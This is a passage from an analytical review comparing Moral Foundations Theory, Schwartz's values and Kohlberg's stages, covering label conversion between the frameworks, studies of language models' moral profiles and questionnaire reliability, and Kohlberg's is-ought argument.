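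The questionnaires are also short, and short scales are noisy. Noise limits how strongly two scales can correlate, even if they measure exactly the same thing:

highest expected correlation = √(reliability of first scale × reliability of second scale)

The reliability of two scales, measured from 0 to 1, limits how strongly they can be expected to correlate. In Miles and Vaisey's data, reliability is only 0.47 for loyalty and 0.45 for tradition, so the highest correlation to expect between them is √(0.47 × 0.45), or about 0.46. For fairness (0.68) and universalism (0.65), the highest correlation to expect is about 0.66. A modest correlation between a foundation and a value can therefore mean that they are different concerns or that the scales are unreliable, and a researcher needs the reliabilities to tell which.

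*Basic value orientations and moral foundations* (Zapko-Willmes, Schwartz and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the two scales measure the same thing, using 924 participants' ratings of themselves and ratings by people who knew them. Having a second rater helps because a person who agrees with everything will score high on both questionnaires, which makes the two scales look more alike than they are. Conservation partly converged with the binding foundations across raters, but self-transcendence did not converge with the individualizing foundations, contrary to the paper's hypothesis.

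Care and fairness align with self-transcendence in Feldman's samples and in Miles and Vaisey's factor analysis, but ratings from acquaintances suggest that the match is looser than people's own answers imply. Zapko-Willmes and colleagues studied 555 pairs of twins and found genetic links between these measures, and also between measures of conservation and the binding foundations. Shared genetic influences don't make two labels interchangeable, though, and for the second pair they found separate genetic factors as well.

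The links between frameworks may also vary from place to place. In a meta-analysis that used social attitudes to represent the foundations, researchers at Victoria University of Wellington found that the connection between values and attitudes depends on the conditions people live in. A rule for converting labels that is based on American answers might therefore not work for Indonesian ones.

Even a strong correlation between questionnaires wouldn't justify converting labels on texts, because it shows only that people who hold one concern tend to hold the other. A single text can express one without the other. Many people who value tradition also respect authority, but a post about baking the family's Easter bread is about tradition and not about authority.

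One American survey, the Kenan Institute for Ethics' *Measuring Morality*, asked the same people questions from all three theories, including the Heinz dilemma from the Defining Issues Test, an MFT scale and Schwartz's questionnaire. The survey is a weak basis for linking Kohlberg's stages to the other two theories, because one dilemma gives only ten of the test's usual 60 points. Miles and Vaisey used the survey but rejected its MFT scale, because the scale's format seemed to affect people's answers so much that it could obscure their content.

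### Which theory better predicts politics

If MFT and Schwartz's theory were interchangeable, a study of political views would lose nothing by using only one of them. Miles and Vaisey tested this on a measure that combined how conservative people said they were with which party they supported. All 19 moral measures together explained 33% of the variation, compared with 21% for demographic characteristics such as age, income and religion. The moral measures still explained 30% without the 97 people who called themselves extremely liberal or extremely conservative.

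The factors that cut across the theories were the best predictors. In a model with all three factors, people who scored one standard deviation higher on order were 0.37 standard deviations more conservative, and people who scored one standard deviation higher on other-focus were 0.28 standard deviations more liberal. Self-focus made no clear difference.

Miles and Vaisey then put all 19 measures into one model to see what each predicted beyond the others. Universalism (−0.23) and care (−0.20) still predicted liberal views, and purity (0.15) and benevolence (0.13) predicted conservative ones. Fairness, loyalty and authority added nothing clear, and neither did conformity, tradition or security. Authority may still be relevant to politics, but conformity, tradition and several similar measures in the model leave little for it to explain.

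Among the individual questions, Universalism's separate contribution came from a statement about equal treatment and equal opportunities and another about caring for nature, which no other scale covered. Purity's contribution came from a statement that some acts are wrong because they are unnatural. The questions about disgust added nothing, even though MFT associates disgust with purity. Researchers could therefore miss environmental concern if they used only MFT labels, or objections to unnatural acts if they used only Schwartz's.

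In a smaller study, *Moral Foundations Theory vs. Schwartz Value Theory*, McNeace and Sinn (2018) wrote four scales based on Schwartz's theory (obedience, status, universalism and self-direction) and gave them the same answer formats as the MFT questionnaire. Obedience and universalism predicted general and social conservatism better than any foundation did. For views on economic issues, MFT's fairness scale was also among the best predictors.

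This is weak evidence because it comes from a student project that recruited participants from social media and university classes. The project also used stepwise regression, which adds predictors according to how well they fit the sample and can easily pick some by luck. To explain the result, McNeace and Sinn suggest that MFT measures values that people have turned into moral demands, and that people can do the same with values outside MFT's list. Miles and Vaisey mention a similar argument that any of Schwartz's values, including achievement, can become moral. If so, translating labels between the frameworks would require knowing both which value a text is about and whether the writer is making a moral demand.

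### Dilemmas with two sets of labels

Texts labelled under both theories provide more direct evidence than questionnaires. For *The Staircase of Ethics*, Wu, Sheng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write 3,302 moral dilemmas, each with five increasingly hard steps and a choice between two actions at every step, for a total of 33,020 actions. Three other language models then assigned each action one of six foundations (the usual five plus liberty) and one of Schwartz's ten values. A label counted if at least two models chose it, and people decided the cases where all three differed.

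| Foundation | Actions | Schwartz's value | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 12,489 | Benevolence | 8,709 |
| Liberty | 6,571 | Security | 6,005 |
| Fairness | 5,266 | Conformity | 4,714 |
| Loyalty | 5,161 | Universalism | 3,225 |
| Authority | 2,418 | Self-direction | 2,109 |
| Purity | 1,115 | Achievement | 2,105 |
| | | Tradition | 1,593 |
| | | Power | 1,592 |
| | | Stimulation | 1,543 |
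| | | Hedonism | 1,488 |

The ideal evidence would be a table counting the actions that share each pair of labels, such as "authority" and "conformity", but the totals alone rule out some simple conversions. Liberty can't simply be translated as self-direction, which seems its natural counterpart, because 6,571 actions are labeled liberty and only 2,109 self-direction. Even if every self-direction action were also labeled liberty, 4,462 liberty actions (68%) would have some other value. Similarly, at least 2,296 of the 4,714 conformity actions must have a foundation other than authority.

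The same arithmetic shows how far these labels differ from the questionnaire results. In Miles and Vaisey's factor analysis, care was closest to universalism. In the dilemmas, at least 9,264 of the 12,489 care actions (74%) are labelled with a value other than universalism, and benevolence is common enough to account for most of them. This makes sense because dilemmas usually involve helping a particular person, but it means the best conversion for care depends on the kind of text.

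Some of the mismatch comes from the labelling rules. Every action had to get exactly one label from each theory, and "none" was not an option. The 6,728 actions labelled power, achievement, hedonism or stimulation therefore also have a foundation label, although some may express no moral concern. Wu and colleagues also required the two actions in each step to have different labels, so if both were caring, one had to get another label.

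The same three models assigned both sets of labels, so the two sets aren't independent. If a model misinterprets an action, both of its labels for that action will probably be wrong, which could make the theories look more closely related than they are.

### Classifiers that work under several theories

A researcher can also label the texts again with a tool that works under any theory, instead of converting old labels. Chen and colleagues tested their prompt on MFT, Schwartz's values, Morality-as-Cooperation (Curry's seven-part alternative to MFT) and the philosopher Bernard Gert's "common morality", which has ten rules, such as not deceiving people and not breaking the law. The prompt did better than random guessing on all ten rules, with F1 scores from 0.41 to 0.81 in clear scenarios and from 0.48 to 0.95 in ambiguous ones.

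Morality-as-Cooperation was harder to test because its labels are rare. Most of its seven categories appear in fewer than 5% of 2,436 passages from descriptions of human societies, and fairness appears in fewer than 1%. The prompt with definitions had the highest F1 for four categories, the prompt without definitions for two, and an older model based on word frequencies for one.

Definitions made no significant difference for MFT. Chen and colleagues suggest that Morality-as-Cooperation differs because its categories are more complex or because the models saw less of it in training. If the second explanation is right, a comparison that gives a model only the category names will favour the better-known theory. Researchers who use a model to label a text under two theories should therefore give it definitions of both sets of categories.

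Chen and colleagues list each of their 16 collections under a single theory, so these results don't show how the theories relate to one another. The scores can't be used to rank the theories either. On kinds of text the fine-tuned comparison models hadn't trained on, the prompt's labels were right 60% of the time for MFT and 87% for Schwartz's values. But the MFT texts describe social norms and the Schwartz texts are language models' answers to provocative questions, so the gap could come from the difference in texts.

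There is better evidence that labels from one theory contain information about another. In *Less Is Moral*, Huixiang Fu and Marian-Andrei Rizoiu built an MFT classifier that also uses scores for Morality-as-Cooperation. A word list first gives each text seven scores, one for each of Curry's categories. The classifier then learns how much weight each of its ten MFT labels (a virtue and a vice per foundation) should give to each category:

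W = softmax(QMᵀ / √d)

Q contains a list of numbers for each MFT label, M contains one for each of Curry's categories in the text, and d is the length of these lists. Multiplying Q by M measures how well each label matches each category, and the softmax function turns the results into weights that add up to 1 for each label. These weights form W, a table with a row for each of the ten labels and a column for each of the seven categories. For example, the classifier might give the loyalty virtue a weight of 0.5 on group loyalty and divide the rest among the other six categories.

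This resembles a translation table, except that it gives partial weights instead of picking one category. It helped on unfamiliar texts, where removing the Morality-as-Cooperation scores lowered F1 from 0.54 to 0.43 on debate arguments and from 0.67 to 0.50 on psychologists' vignettes. These were among the largest drops, but some of the benefit may come from the scores also including whether the wording is positive or negative. The classifier also reads the text itself, so its results don't show that MFT labels can be recovered from Curry's categories alone.

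### Story morals that fit none of the values

A conversion rule also needs a way to handle texts that have no counterpart in the new theory. Such texts are difficult even to count, as Sophie Wu and Andrew Piper found in *Lessons Without Borders?*. They took summaries of 14 novels from 14 countries, translated each into 14 languages, and asked three people per version to write the moral of the story. People wrote 588 morals, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote another 392. The same two models then labeled every moral with Schwartz's ten values, using Chen and colleagues' prompt.

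| Who wrote the moral | No value, according to GPT-4o | No value, according to Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| People | 35.9% | 4.8% |
| Language models | 2.6% | 0.1% |

GPT-4o labelled about 211 of the 588 human morals as falling outside Schwartz's theory, while Gemini labelled only about 28 that way. The theory, texts and prompt were the same, so the difference comes entirely from the choice of model.

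The two models agreed on 85.3% of their yes-or-no decisions, a much higher level of agreement than the table suggests. Each moral required ten decisions, so the models disagreed about 1.5 times per moral on average. A moral counts as having no value only if all ten decisions are no, so a single yes removes it from the count. For example, one reader's moral for a Korean novel was "Fate always finds you." A strict annotator would say that it describes how life works and recommends no goal, while a lenient one might count accepting one's fate as a form of tradition.

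The study is more reliable on which values are common, because the two models ranked the values in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.867. Both also assigned Schwartz's categories more often to morals written by language models than to morals written by people. Security and benevolence were especially common in the language models' morals, while power, achievement and hedonism were rarer than in people's.

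The contrast between people and models may be slightly exaggerated. Wu and Piper replaced about 12% of the human morals because they closely resembled the models' and might have been written by AI, so they may also have removed some morals that people did write and that fit Schwartz's values well. No human annotators labelled the morals, so it is impossible to say whether GPT-4o was too strict or Gemini too lenient.

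### What a translation would require

To build a proper conversion rule, researchers would have to label the same texts under each theory separately and count how often each pair of labels occurs together. Suppose they find 200 texts labelled "authority" under Moral Foundations Theory, of which 100 are labelled "conformity" under Schwartz's theory, 60 "security" and 40 "tradition". The best simple rule, converting every "authority" label to "conformity", would be right for half of these texts.

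Whether 50% is acceptable depends on how well people agree within one theory. If two annotators who both use Schwartz's values choose the same label for 80% of these texts, the rule is much worse than asking a second person. If they agree on only 55%, it is almost as good. The researchers therefore need at least two annotators for each theory, and different people for each, so that nobody's first label influences the second. They should also let annotators answer "none", an option Wu and colleagues did not offer.

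Converting totals is easier than converting single texts. With the same proportions, 1,000 new texts about authority would include roughly 500 about conformity, 300 about security and 200 about tradition, even if nobody could say which were which. But this works only if the new texts resemble the old ones. On a religious forum, a much larger share of the texts about authority would probably be about tradition.

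Including Kohlberg's stages would limit the usable texts to those that give reasons, such as debate arguments. None of Chen and colleagues' 16 collections has labels from all three theories, nor do Wu and colleagues' dilemmas. A first attempt at labeling the same texts under all three could be fairly small. Labeling 1,000 arguments with two annotators per theory would take 6,000 readings, compared with more than 100,000 for the Twitter collection, which had about three annotators per tweet.

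## What each framework concludes about language models

Researchers who test the same language models under different theories can reach very different conclusions about them. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (Neuman, Coleman and Shah, 2025) applied both Moral Foundations Theory (MFT) and Kohlberg's stages to Claude Opus 4.1, DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Medium 3.1 and Perplexity's Sonar-Reasoning-Pro. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models, so the results describe only the versions tested.

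Eight models were asked to rank MFT's five foundations by ethical importance. Five gave the order care, fairness, loyalty, authority, purity. Llama and Claude put authority ahead of loyalty, and Gemini put fairness ahead of care. All eight had care and fairness in the top two places and purity last, which resembles the profile Haidt associates with American liberals.

Each model estimated what percentage of its difficult moral decisions fell at each of Kohlberg's six stages. The models placed most of their own reasoning at Stages 5 and 6, but spread human reasoning more broadly over all six.

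The two results may reflect the same tendency, though a journalist could report the first as "AI leans left" and the second as "AI reasons at a higher moral level than most people." The models' explanations of their rankings described preventing harm and treating people fairly as important everywhere, and loyalty, authority and purity as more dependent on particular groups and traditions. A preference for care and fairness looks liberal under MFT, while an appeal to principles that hold for everyone looks postconventional under Kohlberg's theory.

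The ranking is weak evidence of a liberal profile because it discards the distances between the foundations. Suppose one person rates the five foundations 5, 4.9, 1, 0.9 and 0, and another rates them 5, 4.9, 4.8, 4.7 and 4.6. Both would give the same ranking, but only the first has the liberal profile, since American conservatives also rate care and fairness highly.

The stage percentages are even weaker evidence. To estimate them accurately, a model would need a record of its past decisions and a reliable way to score those decisions. Neuman and colleagues therefore treat the answers as evidence of how models present themselves, not of moral development.

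The eight models also responded to five dilemmas, including Heinz's. All eight approved of Heinz's theft when pressed for an answer. Claude's main reason was that the right to life takes priority, which fits Stage 5. DeepSeek's was that the theft does less harm than a death. An annotator using MFT could label DeepSeek's reason "care", but someone using Kohlberg's manual would want to ask a follow-up question before choosing a stage.

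### Thirteen models at the highest stages

Kasat and colleagues scored what models wrote instead of asking the models to score themselves. Their March 2026 paper covers Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek V3.1, DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout, Ministral 8B and four versions of Qwen3. Several of these models were already old when the paper came out.

Each model answered six dilemmas, about Heinz, a runaway trolley, an overcrowded lifeboat, a doctor deciding whether to tell the truth, stolen food and a broken promise. The researchers used three prompts. One simply asked for a response, another told the model to reason step by step, and a third told it to answer as a moral philosopher. Other language models then assigned a stage to each of more than 600 responses:

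| Stage | Models' responses | Human reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | About 5% |
| 2 | 1% | About 10% |
| 3 | 3% | About 15% |
| 4 | 10% | About 50% |
| 5 | 55% | About 15% |
| 6 | 31% | About 5% |

Kohlberg's Stages 5 and 6 accounted for 86% of the models' responses, compared with about 20% for people. The prompt made little difference, with an average stage of 5.20 for the plain question and 5.61 for the philosopher prompt. Size also made little difference, and the smallest model, Ministral 8B, averaged 5.17.

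Kasat and colleagues also compared the models' reasons with their choices. Most models were fairly consistent, but some gave Stage 5 or 6 reasons for choices that the researchers considered more typical of Stages 3 and 4. The gap was largest for GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B.

According to the "moral ventriloquism" hypothesis, models learn the language of mature moral reasoning during alignment training, which rewards answers that people or other models rate highly, but they don't go through the development that normally underlies such language in people.

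*Probing the Moral Development of Large Language Models through Defining Issues Test* had already applied a test based on Kohlberg's theory to models in 2023. In that test, respondents only rank ready-made considerations, and their rankings yield a P score. Kasat's team had the models give their own reasons, which is closer to Kohlberg's interview, but asked no follow-up questions.

### Does "moral ventriloquism" follow?

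The finding about language is believable, but the inference about what lies behind it is much less secure, partly because of the scoring. The three judges, GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3, gave similar average scores, from 5.35 to 5.47. But all three had been through alignment training and might give too much weight to words like "dignity" and "rights". The paper has no human scores to check them against. Human scores would be useful because language models given the full manual for another stage theory, ego development, matched the expert's stage less than half the time.

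The human reference is only approximate. Kasat and colleagues attribute some of their human figures to the wider literature on moral development and some to the Moral Machine experiment, which asked people whom a self-driving car should spare. People gave no reasons for these choices, so the choices can't show anyone's stage. The comparison also uses written answers from models, while researchers have usually measured ordinary adults' stages in interviews. Neither problem seems large enough to explain a gap between 86% and 20%, but both make its size uncertain.

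The dilemmas are also famous, and textbooks discuss the Heinz dilemma at length, often with sample answers for every stage. A model trained on these textbooks can produce a polished Stage 6 answer without reasoning through the dilemma, as the ventriloquism hypothesis predicts. The same model might reason quite differently about an unfamiliar problem, and these dilemmas can't show whether it does.

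The mismatch between reasons and choices, which seems the most damaging evidence, depends on assigning a stage to a choice. One of the paper's charts labels breaking the rule the "principled" option, on the assumption that it should be more common at higher stages. In Kohlberg's theory, people can reach either answer at any stage. A model that opposes the theft because other patients need the drug just as badly gives a Stage 6 reason, but its choice would count against it on that chart.

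Kasat and colleagues partly test the role of alignment training. Qwen3-30B Coder, a model tuned for programming, presumably had less training on moral questions, and it used fewer moral words. Its average stage was 5.33, higher than that of six other models, including GPT-4o at 5.22, although Kasat and colleagues say its stage scores were lower. If less moral training doesn't change a model's stage, the stage may come from something else, such as the books and essays that all the models learned from.

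They also take it as evidence of ventriloquism that models don't move from low stages to high ones as their size increases. This would be telling if a model's size were like a child's age, but there is no obvious reason to expect that, since even a small model learns mostly from text written by adults.

Some of the paper's numbers contradict one another. To compare models with people, the researchers use the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

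JSD = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ / mᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of people at stage i, qᵢ is the share of a model's responses at that stage, and mᵢ is the average of the two. The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The paper gives the models' range as roughly 0.20 to 0.76 in one place, but says in another that every model exceeds 0.60.

The breakdown by model doesn't settle which is right. It shows Stage 4 responses only for Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4o, at about 11% each, and nothing lower for any model. That would put about 98% of all responses at Stages 5 and 6, not 86%. A model with every response at those two stages would have a divergence of at least 0.61 from the human reference, so 0.20 can't be right for any of the other 11 models. But the pooled percentages in the table above give a divergence of only about 0.36. The paper also says that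 each model reasoned at nearly the same stage across dilemmas, while one chart caption describes DeepSeek V3.1 as notably inconsistent. Most responses are at the top of the scale in all of these versions, but the exact percentage isn't reliable.

A better test would be to change details of a dilemma and see whether the model's reasons and choice change with them. Neuman and colleagues suggest varying the drug's chance of working, the druggist's motives and whether the theft would harm other patients. They already have results for one such pair of dilemmas. Seven of their eight models would pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one. Only Gemini would also push a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, although the numbers are the same. The six that changed their answer objected to killing someone directly or using a person as a means. Their answers therefore depended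 on more than the number of deaths, although this pair of dilemmas is as famous as Heinz.

### How models judge violations of each foundation

A rating scale keeps the distances that a ranking loses. In November 2025 Peter Kirgis used one to compare 21 models with the American public in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus to GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3. They rated 116 short descriptions of bad or odd behaviour from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong), and Kirgis compared their answers with those of a nationally representative sample from a 2015 study:

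difference = average of (model's rating − average human rating)

If people rate a story about disloyalty 2.5 on average and a model rates it 2.1, the story contributes −0.4 to that model's difference for loyalty.

On average, the models judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more severely than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and purity less severely. This is better evidence of a liberal tilt than the ranking. It is only a tilt because the models put the foundations in roughly the same order of severity as people did. The human ratings were about ten years old, and Americans may have changed their minds about some of these acts since then.

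The difference was largest for loyalty, especially among OpenAI's models. One of the loyalty stories is about an employee who jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. Kirgis suggests that loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which companies train their models to value. If he is right, the low loyalty scores are a side effect of training for honesty, and calling them "liberal" would be misleading.

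Almost every company's larger and more capable models were further from the human average, with less weight on loyalty and authority and more on care, fairness and liberty. Researchers would have to test today's models to know whether the trend has continued.

MFT also predicts that models that judge violations of care severely will do the same for fairness, but Kirgis found no strong correlation between the two. Care correlated strongly with authority and purity instead. He thinks that companies' efforts to prevent toxic answers make some models stricter about all kinds of offensive behaviour. Loyalty, authority and purity did correlate with one another, as the theory predicts. The 21 models come from six companies, so there are few independent cases, but a combined "individualizing" score for a model would be based on care and fairness scores that are barely correlated.

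Not all language models show the liberal profile. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier study in which Max Pellert and colleagues gave psychological tests, including the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, to older models such as BERT. The moral norms emphasized in those models' responses were mostly associated with conservatives.

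### Whether questionnaires predict what models do

A questionnaire score is useful mainly if it indicates how a model behaves elsewhere. In October 2025, Jung and colleagues tested whether it does, using 17 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large and several versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5.

The researchers first tested the reliability of the models' answers to the Moral Foundations Questionnaire by reversing the order of its six answer options. The order shouldn't matter to a respondent who has read the options, but averaged over the 17 models, only 58% of answers stayed the same. Llama 3.1 8B kept 40%, and the most consistent model, Llama 3.1 70B, kept 72%.

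Some of these changes were random. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 62% of its answers when the researchers reversed the options and 67% when they only replaced a colon with a question mark, so the order of the options added little to its existing instability. Llama 3.1 8B kept 88% of its answers after the punctuation change, so the order clearly did affect its answers.

The researchers then asked the models for advice on 227 everyday dilemmas, each of which they had linked to one foundation. In one, Julia's boss has deliberately left her colleagues out of an event, and she wonders whether to tell them about it. Advice to keep quiet counts as support for authority. A model's score is the share of dilemmas in which its advice supports the foundation. The table gives averages for the 16 models that followed the instructions well enough:

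| Foundation | Dilemmas | Average support in advice | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 43 | 65% | 59% and 71% |
| Care | 37 | 56% | 44% and 64% |
| Purity | 44 | 51% | 39% and 57% |
| Loyalty | 43 | 37% | 32% and 46% |
| Authority | 60 | 28% | 23% and 34% |

For all five foundations, the correlation between models' questionnaire scores and their advice was negative or only weakly positive. Models with high authority scores, for example, did not tend to give more deferential advice, though they would have if the questionnaire worked. Jung and colleagues conclude that the scores don't reflect how models behave.

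The advice is an imperfect standard, however. In one dilemma, a dog that has always been gentle bites a child badly, and its owner wonders whether to have it put down. The researchers count putting the dog down as the caring choice, but wanting to spare it also shows care. GPT-4o classified which action each piece of advice supported, and it matched human judgments in 88% of the cases the researchers checked. The models' scores are also close together, with a range of only 11 percentage points for authority, so small errors can easily reorder them. These problems could hide a real but modest link.

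Even so, anyone using a questionnaire score to predict a model's behaviour needs evidence that the score predicts it, and this study provides none. The models' advice also differs from their descriptions of themselves. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is in both studies, ranked purity as the least important foundation in Neuman's study. In its advice, it supported purity in 49% of the relevant dilemmas and authority in 34%. The dilemmas for different foundations aren't equally difficult, so this doesn't prove that Gemini gives more weight to purity, but it does show that a ranking of abstract words is a poor guide to the advice a person will get.

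*Value Compass Benchmarks* (Yao, Yi et al., 2025) reports a similar gap. Under MFT, Llama 2 70B Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored implausibly high on questionnaires and moral judgment questions, but much lower when they responded freely to realistic prompts. Yao's team argues that questions with set answers test whether a model knows the approved answer, not whether it acts on it. The comparison covers only two old models, but the argument should apply more strongly to newer ones, which presumably know the approved answers better.

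### Value profiles under Schwartz's theory

Studies based on Schwartz's values draw conclusions about which people the models resemble. In the largest, *Do LLMs Have Values?* (September 2026), Zhang, Chen and colleagues put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. They converted the models' answers into scores on Schwartz's ten values and did the same with the answers of about 95,000 people to the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes.

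To compare a model with a country, they used the Wasserstein distance, which depends on both the averages and the spread of the scores. For a single value and bell-shaped distributions, it is

distance² = (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²

where μ is an average and σ a standard deviation. If a model averages 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a country averages 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.3, the squared distance is 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20. The difference in averages accounts for 80% of it.

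Most of the models were further from their most similar country than any two countries were from each other, a distance of at most 0.484. About 92% of the squared gap came from the averages. On a map of all the profiles, the models clustered at or beyond the edge of the human range. Many of the leading models were closest to a group that makes up about a tenth of the people in the survey and scores high on stimulation, power and self-direction.

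Zhang and colleagues also report that 11 of 21 representative models had less varied scores than any country. This is less surprising given that a country's scores come from thousands of people and a model's come from asking one system repeatedly. A fairer comparison would be with one person who answers the questions many times. The difference in averages doesn't have this problem, but it depends on converting answers from a survey that wasn't designed to measure Schwartz's values.

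The finding that models resemble people who seek excitement and power also fits poorly with Wu and Piper's study, where models' story morals appealed to power less often than people's did. Both studies use the same theory, but the first converts survey answers, while Wu and Piper's labels advice drawn from novels. A model's "value profile" seems to depend on the task as much as its "moral foundations" do.

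The online platform that Yao's team built scores 33 models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, on each of Schwartz's ten values and by default ranks them by their average score. A model can therefore rank high by endorsing every value, although Schwartz's theory is about priorities among values. The platform also picks test questions that bring out differences between models. This helps it find disagreements, such as o3-mini's preference for experiential learning and DeepSeek R1's for traditional teaching, but makes them look larger than they would on ordinary questions.

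In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) asked 35 people and 12 models from the GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen families to sort 140 moral statements, based on Schwartz's circle, into ranked columns. Respondents could not endorse every statement, because only eight could go in the top column, with 28 in the middle one and eight in the bottom one. The models' similarity to people varied by family, and a model could match people well overall but poorly in one part of the circle. The wording of the prompt also affected the results.

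The main measure used by Zheng and colleagues has a serious weakness. It works out which statements belong together from the differences between 35 people, but for a model it uses the differences between ten runs of the same model, which may be mostly noise. A model that put the statements in a sensible order and repeated it exactly every time would get no score. They acknowledge this and use a simpler comparison in such cases.

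### Is there a circle in the models' answers?

None of these studies tests whether models' answers form Schwartz's circle, and there doesn't seem to be a published test of this. Zheng's team compared models with a human pattern rather than with the circle.

The closest evidence comes from *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025), which examined the directions inside a model that correspond to each of Schwartz's ten values when the model expresses them. The paper mapped the part of each direction that was the same whether or not a prompt had asked for the value. The map grouped the values much as Schwartz does, and its two main dimensions captured 72.5% of the variation. A model can represent which values are similar without ranking them consistently, just as a person can know that stimulation and security conflict without strongly preferring either.

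Schwartz's circle of values might appear in a model's answers because of the questionnaire's wording. *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (2025) reports that the value dimensions can be recovered from vectors representing the text of the 57 items in a revised Portrait Values Questionnaire about as well as from human data. If statements about tradition and conformity use similar language, a model may answer them similarly for that reason. The circle would then tell us little about the model's priorities.

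It is also unclear what the questions mean when a model answers them. *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) used the 40-item version of the questionnaire with Gemini, ChatGPT and DeepSeek. Respondents rate how much each person described "is or is not like you". Someone who rates a thrill-seeker as "very much like me" can draw on years of choices, but a model has no comparable history.

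*Value Portrait* (2025) draws its test items from realistic requests, such as letters to an advice column, and uses human answers to link each item to values. The links mostly follow Schwartz's circle. Items that correlated positively with two values usually involved neighbouring values, and a single item could reflect several values, as the theory expects. This makes *Value Portrait* a better instrument for testing models, though the links show only that the circle holds for people, not that it holds for models.

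A direct test would be fairly easy with scores for as many models as Zhang's team had. Researchers would centre each model's scores, correlate the ten values across models, and check whether the correlations fell steadily from neighbouring values to opposite ones. The main difficulty is that models from one company share much of their training, so 106 models provide far fewer than 106 independent cases. The scoring would also need care, because Kim and colleagues found that models often disagreed about whether a text supports a value, and that rewording the prompt moved a rating by 3.6 points on average, on a scale from −10 to 10.

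### Guiding models with a framework

Researchers can also put a framework into the prompt and test whether it improves a model's moral judgments. In *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models*, Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens (2025) did this with MFT, Schwartz's values and two other value systems. They told the models to reason with one value system and one of eight ethical theories, such as care ethics or deontology, and measured how often the answers matched the labels in four collections of moral questions.

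Among 32 combinations tested on two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo, Schwartz's values with care ethics had the highest average accuracy, 62.73%, followed by MFT with deontology at 62.33%. The standard deviations were 6.18 and 7.39 points, so a difference of 0.40 points is no reason to prefer either. The highest score among 32 combinations will also be partly due to luck. Because every value system was paired with an ethical theory, the comparison can't show whether the top result came from Schwartz's values or care ethics.

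A further test on 12 models suggests that the framework added very little. Compared with asking for an answer alone, asking the model to explain its reasoning first raised accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, asking it to reason with Schwartz's values and care ethics raised it by 3.7, and telling it to reason from first principles, with no value system, raised it by 7.3.

The averages hide large differences between models. On questions about duties, the prompt with Schwartz's values and care ethics raised Llama 3.3 70B's score from 68.8% with ordinary reasoning to 75.9%, but lowered Mistral Nemo's from 71.1% to 64.1%. Chakraborty and colleagues found cases in which a model gave the expected answer without a framework but changed it after applying the values too rigidly. They didn't test MFT on all 12 models, so it is unknown whether it would have helped the same ones.

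## Describing moral views and ranking them

When a prompt raises a language model's accuracy on moral questions, the model's answers match people's labels more often. Those answers are morally better only if the people were right, and an accuracy score doesn't measure that. Philosophers call this gap the is-ought problem and trace it to David Hume. Facts about what people do or think don't imply anything about what people ought to do unless they are combined with a premise that contains an "ought".

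Moral Foundations Theory (MFT) and Schwartz's theory describe what people care about. A psychologist can use them to report that one person puts loyalty first and another fairness, but neither theory gives a reason to think that one of them has better morals. Kohlberg had been deeply affected by the Holocaust, and he wanted a theory that people could use to criticise an ideology like the Nazis' as well as to explain how children come to hold their moral views. He therefore claimed that the later stages in his sequence are also morally more adequate.

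### Kohlberg's argument

Kohlberg made his case in a 1971 essay, "From Is to Ought". In its subtitle, he promised to show how psychologists could commit the "naturalistic fallacy" and get away with it. *Moral Development, Religious Thinking, and the Question of a Seventh Stage* (Kohlberg and Power, 1981) defines the fallacy as deriving "ought" statements directly from "is" statements, or reducing the first to the second. Someone commits it by concluding that an act is right because God commands it, or because most people approve of it in a Gallup poll.

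Despite his title, Kohlberg denied that he was deriving an "ought" from an "is". Crysdale (1987), in *From "Is" to "Ought"*, quotes the essay at length, and its argument goes roughly like this:

1. Cultures have different values, but this doesn't show that no principle could settle their disagreements.
2. Psychologists need a definition of moral judgment before they can study how it develops. Kohlberg defined it by its form, as Kant did. A moral judgment is prescriptive, meaning that it concerns what ought to be done, and universalizable, meaning that it applies to everyone in the same position.
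3. People go through the stages in a fixed order. At each new stage they distinguish more considerations and combine them better.
4. These psychological changes have moral counterparts. People who distinguish more become better at separating values from facts, and people who combine considerations better judge different people more consistently.
5. Judgments at later stages therefore fit the definition more fully, which makes them more moral.
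6. Only principles of justice fit it completely, so justice is where moral development leads.

In defending the first step, Kohlberg accused his opponents of the same fallacy. He complained that some social scientists went from "everyone has their own values" to "everyone ought to have their own values". He also pointed out that the American Anthropological Association had asked for tolerance of all values on the grounds that no principle is universal, while treating tolerance as a universal principle.

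### Why the order of the stages is not enough

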